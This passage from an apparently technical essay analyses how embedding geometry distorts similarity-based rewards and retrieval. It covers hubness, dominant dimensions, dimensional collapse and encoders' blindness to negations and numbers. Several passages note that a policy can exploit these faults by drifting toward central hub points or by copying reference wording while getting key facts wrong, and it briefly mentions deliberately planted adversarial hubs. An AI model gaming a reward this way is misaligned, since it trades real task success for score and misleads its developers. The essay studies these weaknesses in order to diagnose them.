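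The same proportions hold in every dimension, so they can't explain why hubs appear only in high dimensions. In three dimensions, 10,000 points are so crowded that each has several others very close to it, and a distant point can't be among its nearest neighbours just by being central. In 100 dimensions, even the best match in direction among 10,000 points usually has a cosine below 0.4, so a central point's head start of 28 is often enough to make it nearer. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs instead.

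### The crossover dimension

In low dimensions, data points are nearer to one another than to the centre. In high dimensions the reverse is true. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, a paper on measuring the quality of generated images, calculate where the change happens for $N$ Gaussian points. They define the crossover dimension $d^*$ as the one in which the median squared distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour equals the average squared distance from a point to the centre, which is $d^*$ itself. It solves

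$$\int_0^\infty P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(N-1,\,F_r(d^*))\ge k\big)\,f(r)\,dr=\tfrac12.$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of a point's squared length $r$, and $F_r(d^*)$ is the chance that another random point lies within squared distance $d^*$ of a point with that squared length. The binomial variable is the number of the other $N-1$ points that lie within that distance. Solving the equation therefore gives the dimension in which, on average, half the points have at least $k$ others as near to them as the centre is.

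Adding points raises the crossover because neighbours get closer, while increasing $k$ lowers it. For $k=1$, solving the equation approximately gives a crossover of about 35 dimensions for 245 points, the number of demonstrations Schaffer and colleagues' robot arm learned from, and 100 dimensions for about a million points.

Suppose the bank for a nearest-reference reward holds 245 Gaussian embeddings in 100 dimensions, and the reward is $\exp(-\text{squared distance to the nearest reference}/\tau)$ with $\tau=100$. This is the robot reward with $k=1$. The table compares an embedding at the centre with new, genuine successes drawn from the same distribution as the references.

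| Candidate | Squared length | Typical squared distance to nearest reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centre, like no success | 0 | 65 | 0.52 |
| Genuine success, two standard deviations nearer the centre | 72 | 116 | 0.31 |
| Typical genuine success | 100 | 138 | 0.25 |
| Genuine success, two standard deviations further out | 128 | 160 | 0.20 |

The centre receives twice the reward of a typical success. Under this formula, the centre of Gaussian data scores highest in any dimension. That is reasonable in two or three dimensions, because examples are densest at the centre, but above the crossover dimension there are no examples near it. Adding a threshold doesn't help, because any cut-off loose enough to accept most genuine successes also accepts the centre.

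Salvy and colleagues show the same failure in standard measures of image generators. They placed "real" and "generated" points on spheres that do not overlap, so every measure should have scored 0. In high dimensions, none of the standard measures did, because generated points were closer to real points than real points were to each other.

Encoders do not produce standard Gaussian data, so these figures will not apply to a real bank. Embeddings scaled to length one can't be at the centre. They get closest by pointing along the mean vector, like the best constant answer, but there may be no output with such an embedding.

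### The dispute over causes

Radovanović and colleagues attribute hubness to high intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to account for the distances in a dataset, and it can be far lower than the number of coordinates the dataset has. Across 50 real datasets, they measured the skewness of 10-occurrences, the number of times each point appears among the 10 nearest neighbors of other points. This skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension.

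They also raised the intrinsic dimension of each dataset to its full number of columns by shuffling each column separately, which preserves the column's distribution but destroys the dependencies between columns. For one set of 216 features of handwritten digits, with an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49. Skewness also rose considerably for most of the other high-dimensional datasets.

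Low and colleagues (2013), whose account Salvy and colleagues adopt, attribute hubness to density gradients instead. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so k-occurrences increase towards the density peaks. Boundaries have the same effect, because a point near an edge has neighbours only further in, and in high dimensions almost every point is near an edge. In a square with sides of length 1, 19% of the area lies within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 99.997% of the volume in a 100-dimensional cube with the same side length. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) also records this objection to the intrinsic-dimension account.

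High dimension and distance concentration are not enough to produce hubs. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere can have any number of dimensions, and their distances concentrate too, but the surface has no edge, centre or density gradient. Salvy and colleagues compared 20,000 such points in 32 dimensions with the same number of Gaussian points. The Gaussian data had strong hubs near the centre and the sphere had none. Distance concentration may also be unnecessary, since Nielsen and colleagues found hubs when they compared language models' internal vectors, including some cases where distances did not concentrate.

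A density gradient isn't enough on its own either. A three-dimensional Gaussian has one, but its skewness in the first table is only 0.12. The evidence fits a combination, in which a gradient or boundary makes some positions closer to the other points and dimension determines how much this affects hubness.

Radovanović and colleagues came close to saying this. They list several settings without a centre, such as points on a torus, where hubs do not arise, and they describe boundaries as the counterpart of centrality. They also restate a theorem by Newman and Rinott (1985) on points with independent coordinates. The theorem depends on the correlation $\beta$ between what one coordinate adds to the distance from $x$ to $y$ and what it adds to the distance from $x$ to $z$. If $\beta=0$, the position of $x$ does not make it closer to other points in general, and 1-occurrences follow a Poisson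 distribution with mean 1, which has no notable hubs. If $\beta>0$, then as first the dimension and then the number of points go to infinity, the chance that a given point is any other point's nearest neighbour falls to zero, while the variance of the 1-occurrence becomes infinite. For Gaussian data and squared distance, $\beta$ is the 1/4 calculated above.

*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) raises the separate question of why hubs should appear among the $k$ nearest neighbours but not among all neighbours within a fixed radius. Part of the answer is that a fixed radius makes the relation symmetric. If $x$ is within the radius of $y$, then $y$ is within the radius of $x$, so no point can be a neighbour to many while having few itself. But points nearer the centre still have more neighbours. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, a point two standard deviations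 nearer the centre has about 16% of the data within a squared distance of 150, compared with 1.5% for a typical point. A reward that used references within a radius instead of the nearest references would therefore be open to the same error.

Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie closer to the centres of these clusters than to the overall mean. In a dataset of spoken letters, a point's 10-occurrence had a rank correlation of −0.31 with its distance from the overall mean and −0.76 with its distance from the nearest cluster's mean. The −0.76 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made that correlation strongest. Still, a bank that contains several kinds of success probably has a separate hub region for each.

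### Why more data and unit length do not remove hubs

A density gradient is a property of the distribution, so drawing more points doesn't flatten it. Salvy and colleagues conclude that a larger sample can't eliminate hubness, which is right in practice but too strong in theory. Radovanović and colleagues note that if the number of points goes to infinity before the dimension does, hubs vanish in all the settings that had been studied. With enough data, every point has close neighbours, as in three dimensions.

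The obstacle is the number of points needed. If the crossover for $k=1$ is a rough guide, the required number of Gaussian points grows by a factor of about 3.5 for every ten extra dimensions. A million points at 100 dimensions becomes about $10^{21}$ at 384, the dimension of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings. Real embeddings have a lower intrinsic dimension and would need far fewer points, but a reference bank typically has only hundreds or thousands of entries.

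Reducing the number of coordinates doesn't easily fix hubness either. When Radovanović and colleagues reduced several real datasets by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, the skewness stayed about the same until few coordinates remained. By then the reduction was probably also discarding information.

Scaling every vector to length one does remove hubs from Gaussian data centred on the origin, because the directions of such points are spread evenly over the sphere. Embeddings are not spread evenly. For a unit vector $x$ and a mean vector $m$,

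$$\|x-m\|^2=1+\|m\|^2-2\,x\cdot m,$$

so the vectors nearest the mean are those that lean towards it, and they keep their advantage after scaling. Clusters on the sphere create density gradients of their own. Averaged over the datasets and encoders that Salvy and colleagues tested, projection to unit length reduced the share of antihubs from 20% to 12%. The most popular 1% of points had been neighbours 8.8 times as often as the average point, and this fell to 6.0.

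Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, are more optimistic about cosine. They studied search programs that move through a graph of neighbouring vectors, and counted how often the programs visited each vector. The counts became more skewed as the dimension rose under Euclidean distance, but showed no dramatic skew under cosine even at 1,536 dimensions. However, visits during a search are only an indirect sign of k-occurrence, and cosine does not reliably prevent hubness. The dataset with the highest skewness (8.8) in Radovanović and colleagues' collection consisted of word counts from 2,000 film reviews, compared by cosine.

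### Hubness in common encoders

Salvy and colleagues measured 5-occurrences in four image encoders, each on four image collections, and in CLAP, an audio encoder, on one music collection. They report the share of points that are antihubs, and the ratio of the average 5-occurrence among the 1% of points with the highest 5-occurrences to the average among all points. Without hubness, the ratio would be slightly above 2 and the share of antihubs below 1%.

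| Encoder | Dimensions | Popularity of top 1% (multiple of average) | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8 to 16.6 | 20 to 31% |
| InceptionV3 | 2,048 | 5.7 to 12.9 | 20 to 28% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 to 10.1 | 20 to 26% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 to 6.5 | 10 to 14% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | 4.9 | 9% |

Even in the mildest image case, DINOv2 on the ImageNet collection, one image in ten was never among the five nearest neighbours of any other image. In bedroom photographs embedded with the same encoder, one image was among the five nearest neighbours of 62 others, compared with an average of 5. The encoders with the fewest dimensions had the least hubness, but the five encoders also differ in design and training data, so dimension may not be the reason. VGG16 and DINOv3 have the same number of dimensions, but their worst cases of hubness differ widely.

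### Three different faults in a reward

When neighbours are counted within one dataset, all points have the same role. A similarity-based reward compares candidates with references, so the harm hubness does depends on whether the hubs are candidates or references.

A hub reference is the nearest reference for many candidates unrelated to it. In a bank with success weights, like the one Krishnan and Evans use for social-media posts, a popular hub would pass its high weight on to unrelated posts. This gets worse as the candidates vary less. If all candidates sat at the mean of the bank, the reference closest to the mean would be nearest to all of them. Shigeto and colleagues argue similarly that in classification, pulling the labelled examples together should reduce hubs, while pulling the queries together should promote them. By the same reasoning, a policy whose outputs have become alike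 would be more exposed to hub references than a varied one, although this is an inference from the geometry.

Some hubs are legitimate. When language models predict the next word, the "neighbours" of a text are the most likely next tokens, and Nielsen and colleagues found that the hubs there are common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often good guesses. On one collection of texts, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it was not. Similarly, a reference may be close to many candidates because it shows an especially typical success. Embedding a set of known failures and counting how often each reference is the nearest one would help to distinguish such references from hubs that are errors.

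A hub candidate is an output that lies close to many references at once, such as the one at the exact centre in the table of rewards. Salvy and colleagues found a mild example among computer-generated images of bedrooms, one of which fell into the neighbourhoods of 64 real photographs. This fault is the most worrying of the three for training, because the policy can move its outputs towards such points while the references stay fixed. A high average score against the entire bank, including references for other prompts or tasks, is the sign of a hub candidate.

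An antihub reference is a valid example that almost never affects a score, because candidates similar to it are either closer to a more central reference or not near any reference. Salvy and colleagues describe the regions around antihubs as blind spots, where generated images get no credit for realism. The problem is less severe in a reward that uses distance directly. With $k=1$, an exact copy of an antihub still scores 1, but a new success of the same unusual kind scores lower than a common one (0.20 against 0.25 in the last row of the table of rewards). With larger $k$, even the copy scores lower, because its other nearest references are far away. A developer can look for antihub references by scoring genuine successes that are not in the bank and listing the references that never appear among the nearest. If those references share a feature, such as an unusual camera angle or a rare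 but correct way of doing the task, the reward is likely to steer a policy away from it.

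## When a few dimensions decide the score

Subtracting the mean vector does not correct the second form of anisotropy, unequal variance. The few directions along which the embeddings differ most can still determine most of the scores. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), penalising a language model for high average cosines changed the mean of its embeddings but not how evenly their variance was spread across directions.

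### How variance turns into influence

Let $u$ and $v$ be two embeddings drawn independently from the same collection, with the mean already subtracted. Measure them along the collection's principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(u\cdot v)=\sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

Because of the square, a direction with ten times the variance of another contributes a hundred times as much to the differences between scores.

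For example, suppose every embedding has four independent coordinates. The first is $+4$ or $-4$ and the others are $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. The mean is zero and random pairs have an average cosine of 0, so neither check for a shared direction would find a problem. But the first coordinate accounts for 84% of the variance of the embeddings (16 of 19) and 99% of the variance of the scores (256 of 259). Suppose it records whether a text ends in a full stop, and the other three record the content. The reference is $(4,1,1,1)$.

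| Candidate | Cosine | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Right content, no full stop: (−4, 1, 1, 1) | −0.68 | 1 |
| Wrong content, full stop: (4, −1, −1, −1) | 0.68 | −1 |

Every candidate that agrees with the reference on the first coordinate scores at least 0.68, and every other candidate scores at most −0.68. Content affects only the order within each group. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as standardisation does, would change the two scores to 0.5 and −0.5 and put the right answer first.

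### Dominant dimensions in language models

Real language models can come close to this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) took the vectors that BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet compute for each token, split the cosine into one term per coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied about 99% of the average cosine. In two older sets of word vectors, no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth.

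A large average contribution is harmless if the coordinate has nearly the same value in every vector, since a constant doesn't affect the ranking. So Timkey and van Schijndel also deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

| Vectors | One coordinate deleted | Three deleted |
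|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2, last layer | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 57% | 30% |
| BERT, last layer | 21% | 21% |
| XLNet, last layer | 3% | 2% |

In XLNet's last layer, a single coordinate almost entirely determines which tokens count as similar. After the mean was subtracted, one to three coordinates still dominated cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

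These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities of words barely changed, although the mismatch between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Across most layers of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

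BERTScore compares token vectors of this kind. Its developers found that its agreement with human judgments of translations drops sharply in the models' final layers. Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest that these layers still contain the information about meaning that they seemed to have lost. When the two researchers corrected for the dominant coordinates, the later layers matched human ratings of word similarity at least as well as the middle layers did.

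### Current encoders

To compare encoders it helps to have one number for how many directions the embeddings really use. A common measure of this effective rank is the participation ratio:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of dimensions when all variances are equal, and 1 when one direction has all the variance. In the four-coordinate example it is $19^2/259\approx1.4$.

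Parupudi reports this ratio as a fraction of each encoder's dimensions, along with the share of variance in the largest coordinate. The last column below is that fraction multiplied by the number of dimensions. The first two encoders are ordinary language models, and the others had further training for similarity.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Variance in largest coordinate | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
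| GPT-2 | 768 | 41% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 15% | 7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 2.6% | 33 |
| BGE-base | 768 | 0.3% | 118 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 1,024 | 0.2% | 119 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 0.4% | 142 |

Multilingual E5-large has one of the longest mean vectors that Ren and colleagues measured, but no dominant coordinate. The two forms of anisotropy can therefore occur separately, so a developer has to check for both. Of the ten encoders trained for similarity in Parupudi's study, only E5-Mistral had more than 0.5% of its variance in one coordinate. It had 2.6%, about a hundred times what that coordinate would have if variance were spread evenly.

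Cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the correct labels on seven datasets for the nine encoders whose largest coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, compared with 0.60 for the other ten encoders. Deleting the ten directions of greatest variance raised the lower average to 0.42, while deleting ten random directions made little difference. Dominant directions therefore seem to cause part of the gap, but most of the gap remains after they are removed. A reward that uses the raw internal vectors of a language model is much more exposed to this problem than one that uses an ordinary sentence encoder.

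Other work also finds that current encoders spread information widely over their coordinates. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a 2025 result that deleting a random half of the coordinates does little damage to retrieval and classification. Coarse distinctions can need very few coordinates. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two large encoders classified texts almost as well with 8 coordinates as with several thousand, though E5-large lost about 13 points when cut to 128. Such cuts hurt retrieval and graded similarity, which depend on finer differences, more than they hurt classification.

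### Dimensional collapse

Dimensional collapse is the extreme case, in which embeddings hardly vary along many directions. It can happen even in contrastive training, which pushes the embeddings of different inputs apart and so should spread them over the whole space. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR, an image model that learns to match two randomly altered copies of the same picture, and found that its 128-dimensional embeddings had almost no variance along a number of directions.

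Counting non-zero variances can miss this. Suppose that 8 of 128 directions have variance 1 and the other 120 have variance 0.01. The ordinary rank is 128, but the effective rank is

$$\frac{(8+1.2)^2}{8+0.012}\approx 10.6.$$

Jing and colleagues identify two mechanisms. The simplest model of the first is an encoder with one layer, $z=Wx$, whose weights change during training according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W\,(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1).$$

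$\Sigma_0$ measures how much different pictures vary in each direction, and $\Sigma_1$ measures how much the altered copies of one picture vary. Both are weighted averages over the training batch. The bracket is negative along any direction where the copies vary more than the pictures do, and the weights there shrink towards zero. For instance, if the alterations include strong random recolouring, the encoder could lose its sensitivity to colour.

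The second mechanism requires a second layer but can occur without strong alterations. Each layer stretches every direction by some factor, and during training each factor grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so directions that start with small factors are stretched less and less relative to the others. The main theorems cover linear networks whose outputs are not scaled to length one, so they explain how collapse can arise but don't predict how far it goes in a particular encoder.

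The layer that supplies the reward's vectors also matters. SimCLR adds a network called the projector on top of its encoder and computes the training loss from the projector's output. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes collapse in the vectors after the projector but not in those before it.

A difference that lies in a collapsed direction costs a candidate nothing. Suppose that two outputs differ by $\delta$ in some property and that the encoder multiplies such differences by $\sigma$. If the embeddings have length one, the cosine between them is

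$$1-\tfrac12\sigma^2\delta^2.$$

With $\delta=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the cosine is 0.875, so a reward can reflect the difference. With $\sigma=0.01$, the cosine rises to 0.99999. With $\sigma=0$, the two embeddings are identical, and every reward formula gives both outputs the same score against any bank of references. If colour has collapsed in this way, a robot that picks up the red cube instead of the green one gets full credit. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards can't restore a difference that the encoder has erased, though it can magnify a small one, along with any noise in that direction.

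### When training leaves the scale free

Even without collapse, the scale of a coordinate may be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for some linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model learns one vector per user and one per item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Doubling the first coordinate of every item vector and halving that of every user vector leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

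Two items at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0. Doubling their first coordinates gives $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Doubling their second coordinates gives a cosine of −0.6. All three versions make the same recommendations, so we can't determine from the model's performance whether the items are similar, unrelated or opposed.

Whether this freedom exists depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large values that reduces overfitting. Let $X$ record which users chose which items, let the rows of $XA$ be the user vectors, and let the rows of $B$ be the item vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives:

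$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^{\top}\|^2+\lambda\|AB^{\top}\|^2,$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^{\top}\|^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right).$$

The first objective penalises only the product $AB^\top$. Replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$, for any invertible diagonal matrix $D$, leaves both that product and the objective unchanged. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of $D$ makes the cosine between every two different items 0. The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique values are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

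They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but don't prove it. Bouhsine replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) that the arbitrariness disappears if training scales the vectors to length one before computing the loss, as it does for CLIP and many sentence encoders. Stretching a coordinate would then generally change the vectors' lengths, which the training does not allow. The proof overlooks special arrangements, such as the two items above. Once scaled to length one, they can be stretched along one axis and shrunk along the other so that their lengths stay the same but their cosine changes. The conclusion should still hold for a large and varied set of embeddings.

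The result of Steck and colleagues is therefore a weak objection to rewards based on contrastive encoders, but a stronger one to rewards based on a language model's raw internal vectors, because training does not directly determine their cosines. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) generalises the point to any invertible linear change of a network's internal vectors, which preserves their information but can alter their cosines. This may also be why the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 matter so little to its predictions, since later weights can scale down a huge coordinate that cosine similarity counts in full.

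### Negations and changed numbers

Even when cosine similarity is uniquely determined, it can measure the wrong thing. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight recent general-purpose encoders on sentences, their paraphrases and their negations. BGE-base gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine of 0.88 with a paraphrase and 0.96 with its negation. Over a larger set of close paraphrases, the eight encoders rated the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average (chance is 50%). On a harder test with antonyms and double negatives, they picked the right one of three sentences 59% of the time (chance is 33%).

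Encoders do worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best result for any encoder and number format was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8. This task is harder than what most similarity rewards require, because the encoder has to know that 20 is more than 15. If a reward compares answers with the reference "20%", the encoder only has to place the answer "20%" closer to the reference than the answer "5%".

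In that simpler setting, problems arise when the correct candidate uses different words. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each of 8,327 texts with a near-copy that had one fact wrong and with a faithful rewrite. A small current encoder scored the near-copy as more similar to the original in 99.58% of cases, with average cosines of 0.992 for the near-copy and 0.827 for the rewrite. Plashchinsky's reward with $\alpha=3$ would turn those averages into about 0.98 and 0.57. The test is severe because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. The gap was smaller for shorter rewrites, but even the least expanded quarter scored 0.12 below the near-copies on average.

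The high similarity between an instruction and its reversal may partly reflect shared wording rather than blindness to meaning, since reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it changes most of the words. In the test sentences of *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original (shared words as a fraction of all the words in either text), and full restatements about 0.06. With one encoder, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug", in otherwise matching instructions, had a cosine of 0.96. But when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the paraphrase had the higher cosine in 79% to 90% of comparisons with the two strongest encoders. The sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, and some encoders did no better than chance on related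 tests.

The harm to a reward therefore depends on the candidate answers. A good encoder will often rank right and wrong answers correctly when their wording is equally close to the reference. But a policy that reproduces the usual phrasing without getting the crucial word or number right can outscore a correct answer that is worded differently.

### Geometry, or what the encoder learned to ignore

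Dominant dimensions don't explain these errors well. Cao's test included encoders from the BGE and E5 families, and apart from E5-Mistral, the models from those families in the table above have well-spread variance. A long mean vector is also a poor explanation, because it adds the same constant to the cosines of the paraphrase and the negation.

The encoder usually preserves the information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in a text encoder that shares an embedding space with images, adding "not" to a phrase moves its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the embedding's length. That direction alone ranked images correctly for a negated phrase about 70% of the time. Cao left the encoders unchanged and learned one weight for each coordinate from 1,000 examples, which raised the average score on the harder negation test from 59% to 75%.

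The embeddings also seem to retain numbers. Deng and colleagues used linear regression to recover the number in each answer from its embedding, and report adjusted $R^2$ values from 1.01 to 4.98. Values above 1 are meaningless as a measure of fit, and arise here because the adjustment breaks down when embeddings have more coordinates than there are test answers. Undoing the adjustment, assuming 300 test answers, gives an ordinary $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for 11 of the 13 encoders. A linear formula can therefore recover much of the variation in the numbers, even though cosine similarity barely reflects it.

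The most likely cause is training. Deng and colleagues suggest that encoders learn to capture the overall meaning of a sentence or paragraph and give little attention to the numbers in it. Contrastive training fits this account, because the encoder mostly learns to tell a text's true partner from texts on other subjects, and the subject is usually enough for that. A "not" or a changed digit rarely makes a difference to this task, so little in training leads the encoder to give it much weight. Training therefore leaves the relevant directions with too little scale, and the resulting errors are geometric in that sense.

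Retraining supports this explanation but also shows its limits. Adeola trained the small encoder further on 66,610 examples, with the faithful rewrite as the positive match and the near-copy with the wrong fact as the negative. The gap between the two cosines shifted toward the faithful rewrite in 98.5% of test cases, but the encoder still scored the wrong near-copy higher in about 71%. It also became worse at judging summaries. The rank correlation between its cosines and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because the encoder had learned to treat a missing fact much like a wrong one.

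## What retrieval and language research has found about hubs

Most of the evidence that hubs cause errors comes from retrieval. A retrieval system embeds a query, ranks stored items by their similarity to it and returns the top few. A hub that appears in the results of an unrelated query takes a place that a relevant item could have had.

### Songs and translated words

Music researchers encountered hubs years before anyone explained them. Aucouturier and Pachet (2004), in *Improving Timbre Similarity*, were trying to improve a measure that compares songs by their overall sound. They found that the same songs made up most of the wrong matches, whatever song the search started from. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, rescaled distances to reduce hubness. They tested this on many public datasets and reported significantly better retrieval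 in a real application. That suggests hubs had been causing some of the errors, although rescaling distances can also help for other reasons.

Hubs also caused errors in automatic word translation. One method uses a list of known translations to learn a linear map from, say, English word vectors to Italian ones. To translate a new word, it maps the word's vector and looks up the nearest Italian word. Dinu and Baroni (2014) found that this method returned a few words as the translation of many unrelated ones. Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015) studied the same failure in zero-shot labelling, where a map from pictures to word vectors is used to name kinds of objects that were absent from its training examples.

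The map itself makes hubs more likely, because a least-squares map predicts vectors that vary less than the true ones. In each coordinate, the variance of its predictions $\hat{y}$ on the training pairs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})=R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the map explains. If $R^2=0.5$, the mapped English words have only half the variance of the Italian words. They bunch around the mean, and the Italian words closest to the mean become the nearest neighbours of many of them. This is the situation Shigeto and colleagues warned about, in which pulling the queries together promotes hubs.

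### Finding images and videos from a description

Image and video search provides the clearest recent measurements, because the benchmarks record which item each caption describes. The usual score is recall at 1, the share of queries whose first result is correct. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this score before and after a correction that evens out how often the system retrieves each item. If recall rises, hubs were probably displacing correct answers.

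| Benchmark | Model | Skewness, before and after | Recall at 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | CLIP as released | 2.24 → 0.07 | 58.8% → 69.3% |
| MS-COCO (photographs) | CLIP, trained further | 2.03 → 1.05 | 47.5% → 51.6% |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | CLIP4Clip | 1.87 → 0.46 | 43.9% → 49.6% |
| DiDeMo (videos) | X-Pool | 1.18 → 0.36 | 47.3% → 53.1% |

These gains probably overstate the harm hubs do. The correction used all the test queries at once, which a working search engine doesn't have. It also assumes that every item should come up equally often, which is true of these benchmarks by design but seldom elsewhere. When Pan and colleagues estimated the correction from training data instead, recall on Flickr30k still rose to 67.1%, but on MSR-VTT it reached only 45.2%. Hubs may still be harmful on MSR-VTT despite the small gain, since the training captions may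 have been a poor guide to which videos are hubs.

A single natural hub does little damage. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 MS-COCO photographs with 25,000 captions, and the most popular photograph came first for 102 of them. Each photograph has five captions of its own, so at least 97 of those results were wrong according to the benchmark. The benchmark's labels miss some good matches. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *NeighborRetr* that ECCV Caption, a version rechecked by people and models, has 3.6 times as many correct captions. That would be 18 per photograph instead of five, and at least 84 of the 102 results would still be wrong. But 102 captions are only 0.4% of the queries, so losses like those in the table probably come from a large number of mild hubs. People can also make hubs on purpose, and those can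 reach far more queries than natural ones.

Using CLIP on the ECCV Caption dataset, Lin and colleagues counted how often each photograph was among the 15 nearest to a caption. The photographs with the highest counts were mostly irrelevant to the captions they were retrieved for, and many others were hardly ever retrieved. To judge relevance beyond the labelled pairs, the researchers compared captions using CLIP's own text encoder, so they could have missed some of CLIP's mistakes.

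Measures of hubness are a poor guide to accuracy, however. In the table above, DiDeMo has the lowest initial skewness but the second-largest gain. Lin and colleagues also measured hubness in six published systems that search MSR-VTT, and found that between 34% and 78% of the videos were antihubs. DiCoSA had the fewest antihubs, at 34%, and a recall at 1 of 47.5%, while DiffusionRet had 55% antihubs and a recall at 1 of 49.0%. In their own system, extra training terms against hubs and antihubs cut the share of antihubs from 63% to 23%, but the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10 rose only from 68.2% to 69.2%.

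A small test on text gave a similar result. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) embedded 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances. With $k=8$, the skewness was 1.12 for an OpenAI encoder, 1.19 for CLAP and 1.97 for a version of BGE, compared with 0.37 for a random baseline. The researchers also built reference similarities, based largely on musicians' groupings of the terms, and BGE matched these better than CLAP did despite its higher skewness.

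### Passages for language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages and gives them to a language model before it answers. If a hub displaces the relevant passage, the model has to answer without that passage.

*HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case. The test retrieved ten passages for each of 6,980 questions, drawing on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions and passages. With one encoder, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved, and the other 2,550 filled all 69,800 places. At least 30% of the passages had to be left out because there were fewer places than passages, and random retrieval would have left out about half. The skewness of the retrieval counts was 141.4, which is what five equally popular passages would produce if they were far ahead of all the rest.

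This encoder was unusual because it worked in hyperbolic (curved) space and took each embedding from a single marker token instead of averaging over the text. *HypRAG* presents the single-token method as a bad choice. The 97.45% is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical result, although ordinary averaging also produced severe hubness, with about four times the skewness of the averaging method that the paper recommends.

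Two other papers from 2026 make broader claims about retrieval-augmented generation. Lopez Fune's evidence is entirely simulated, using 500 points drawn from each of several distributions in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension $d$ rose, hubness increased, small perturbations changed the nearest neighbour more often, and searches found the relevant item less often. The nearest neighbour becomes less stable because the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so less noise can reverse their order. But the coordinates were independent, so the points had as many intrinsic dimensions as coordinates, whereas real embeddings have fewer. The experiments also used no language model, and the paper's proxy for hallucination risk is just the rate at which the search misses relevant items.

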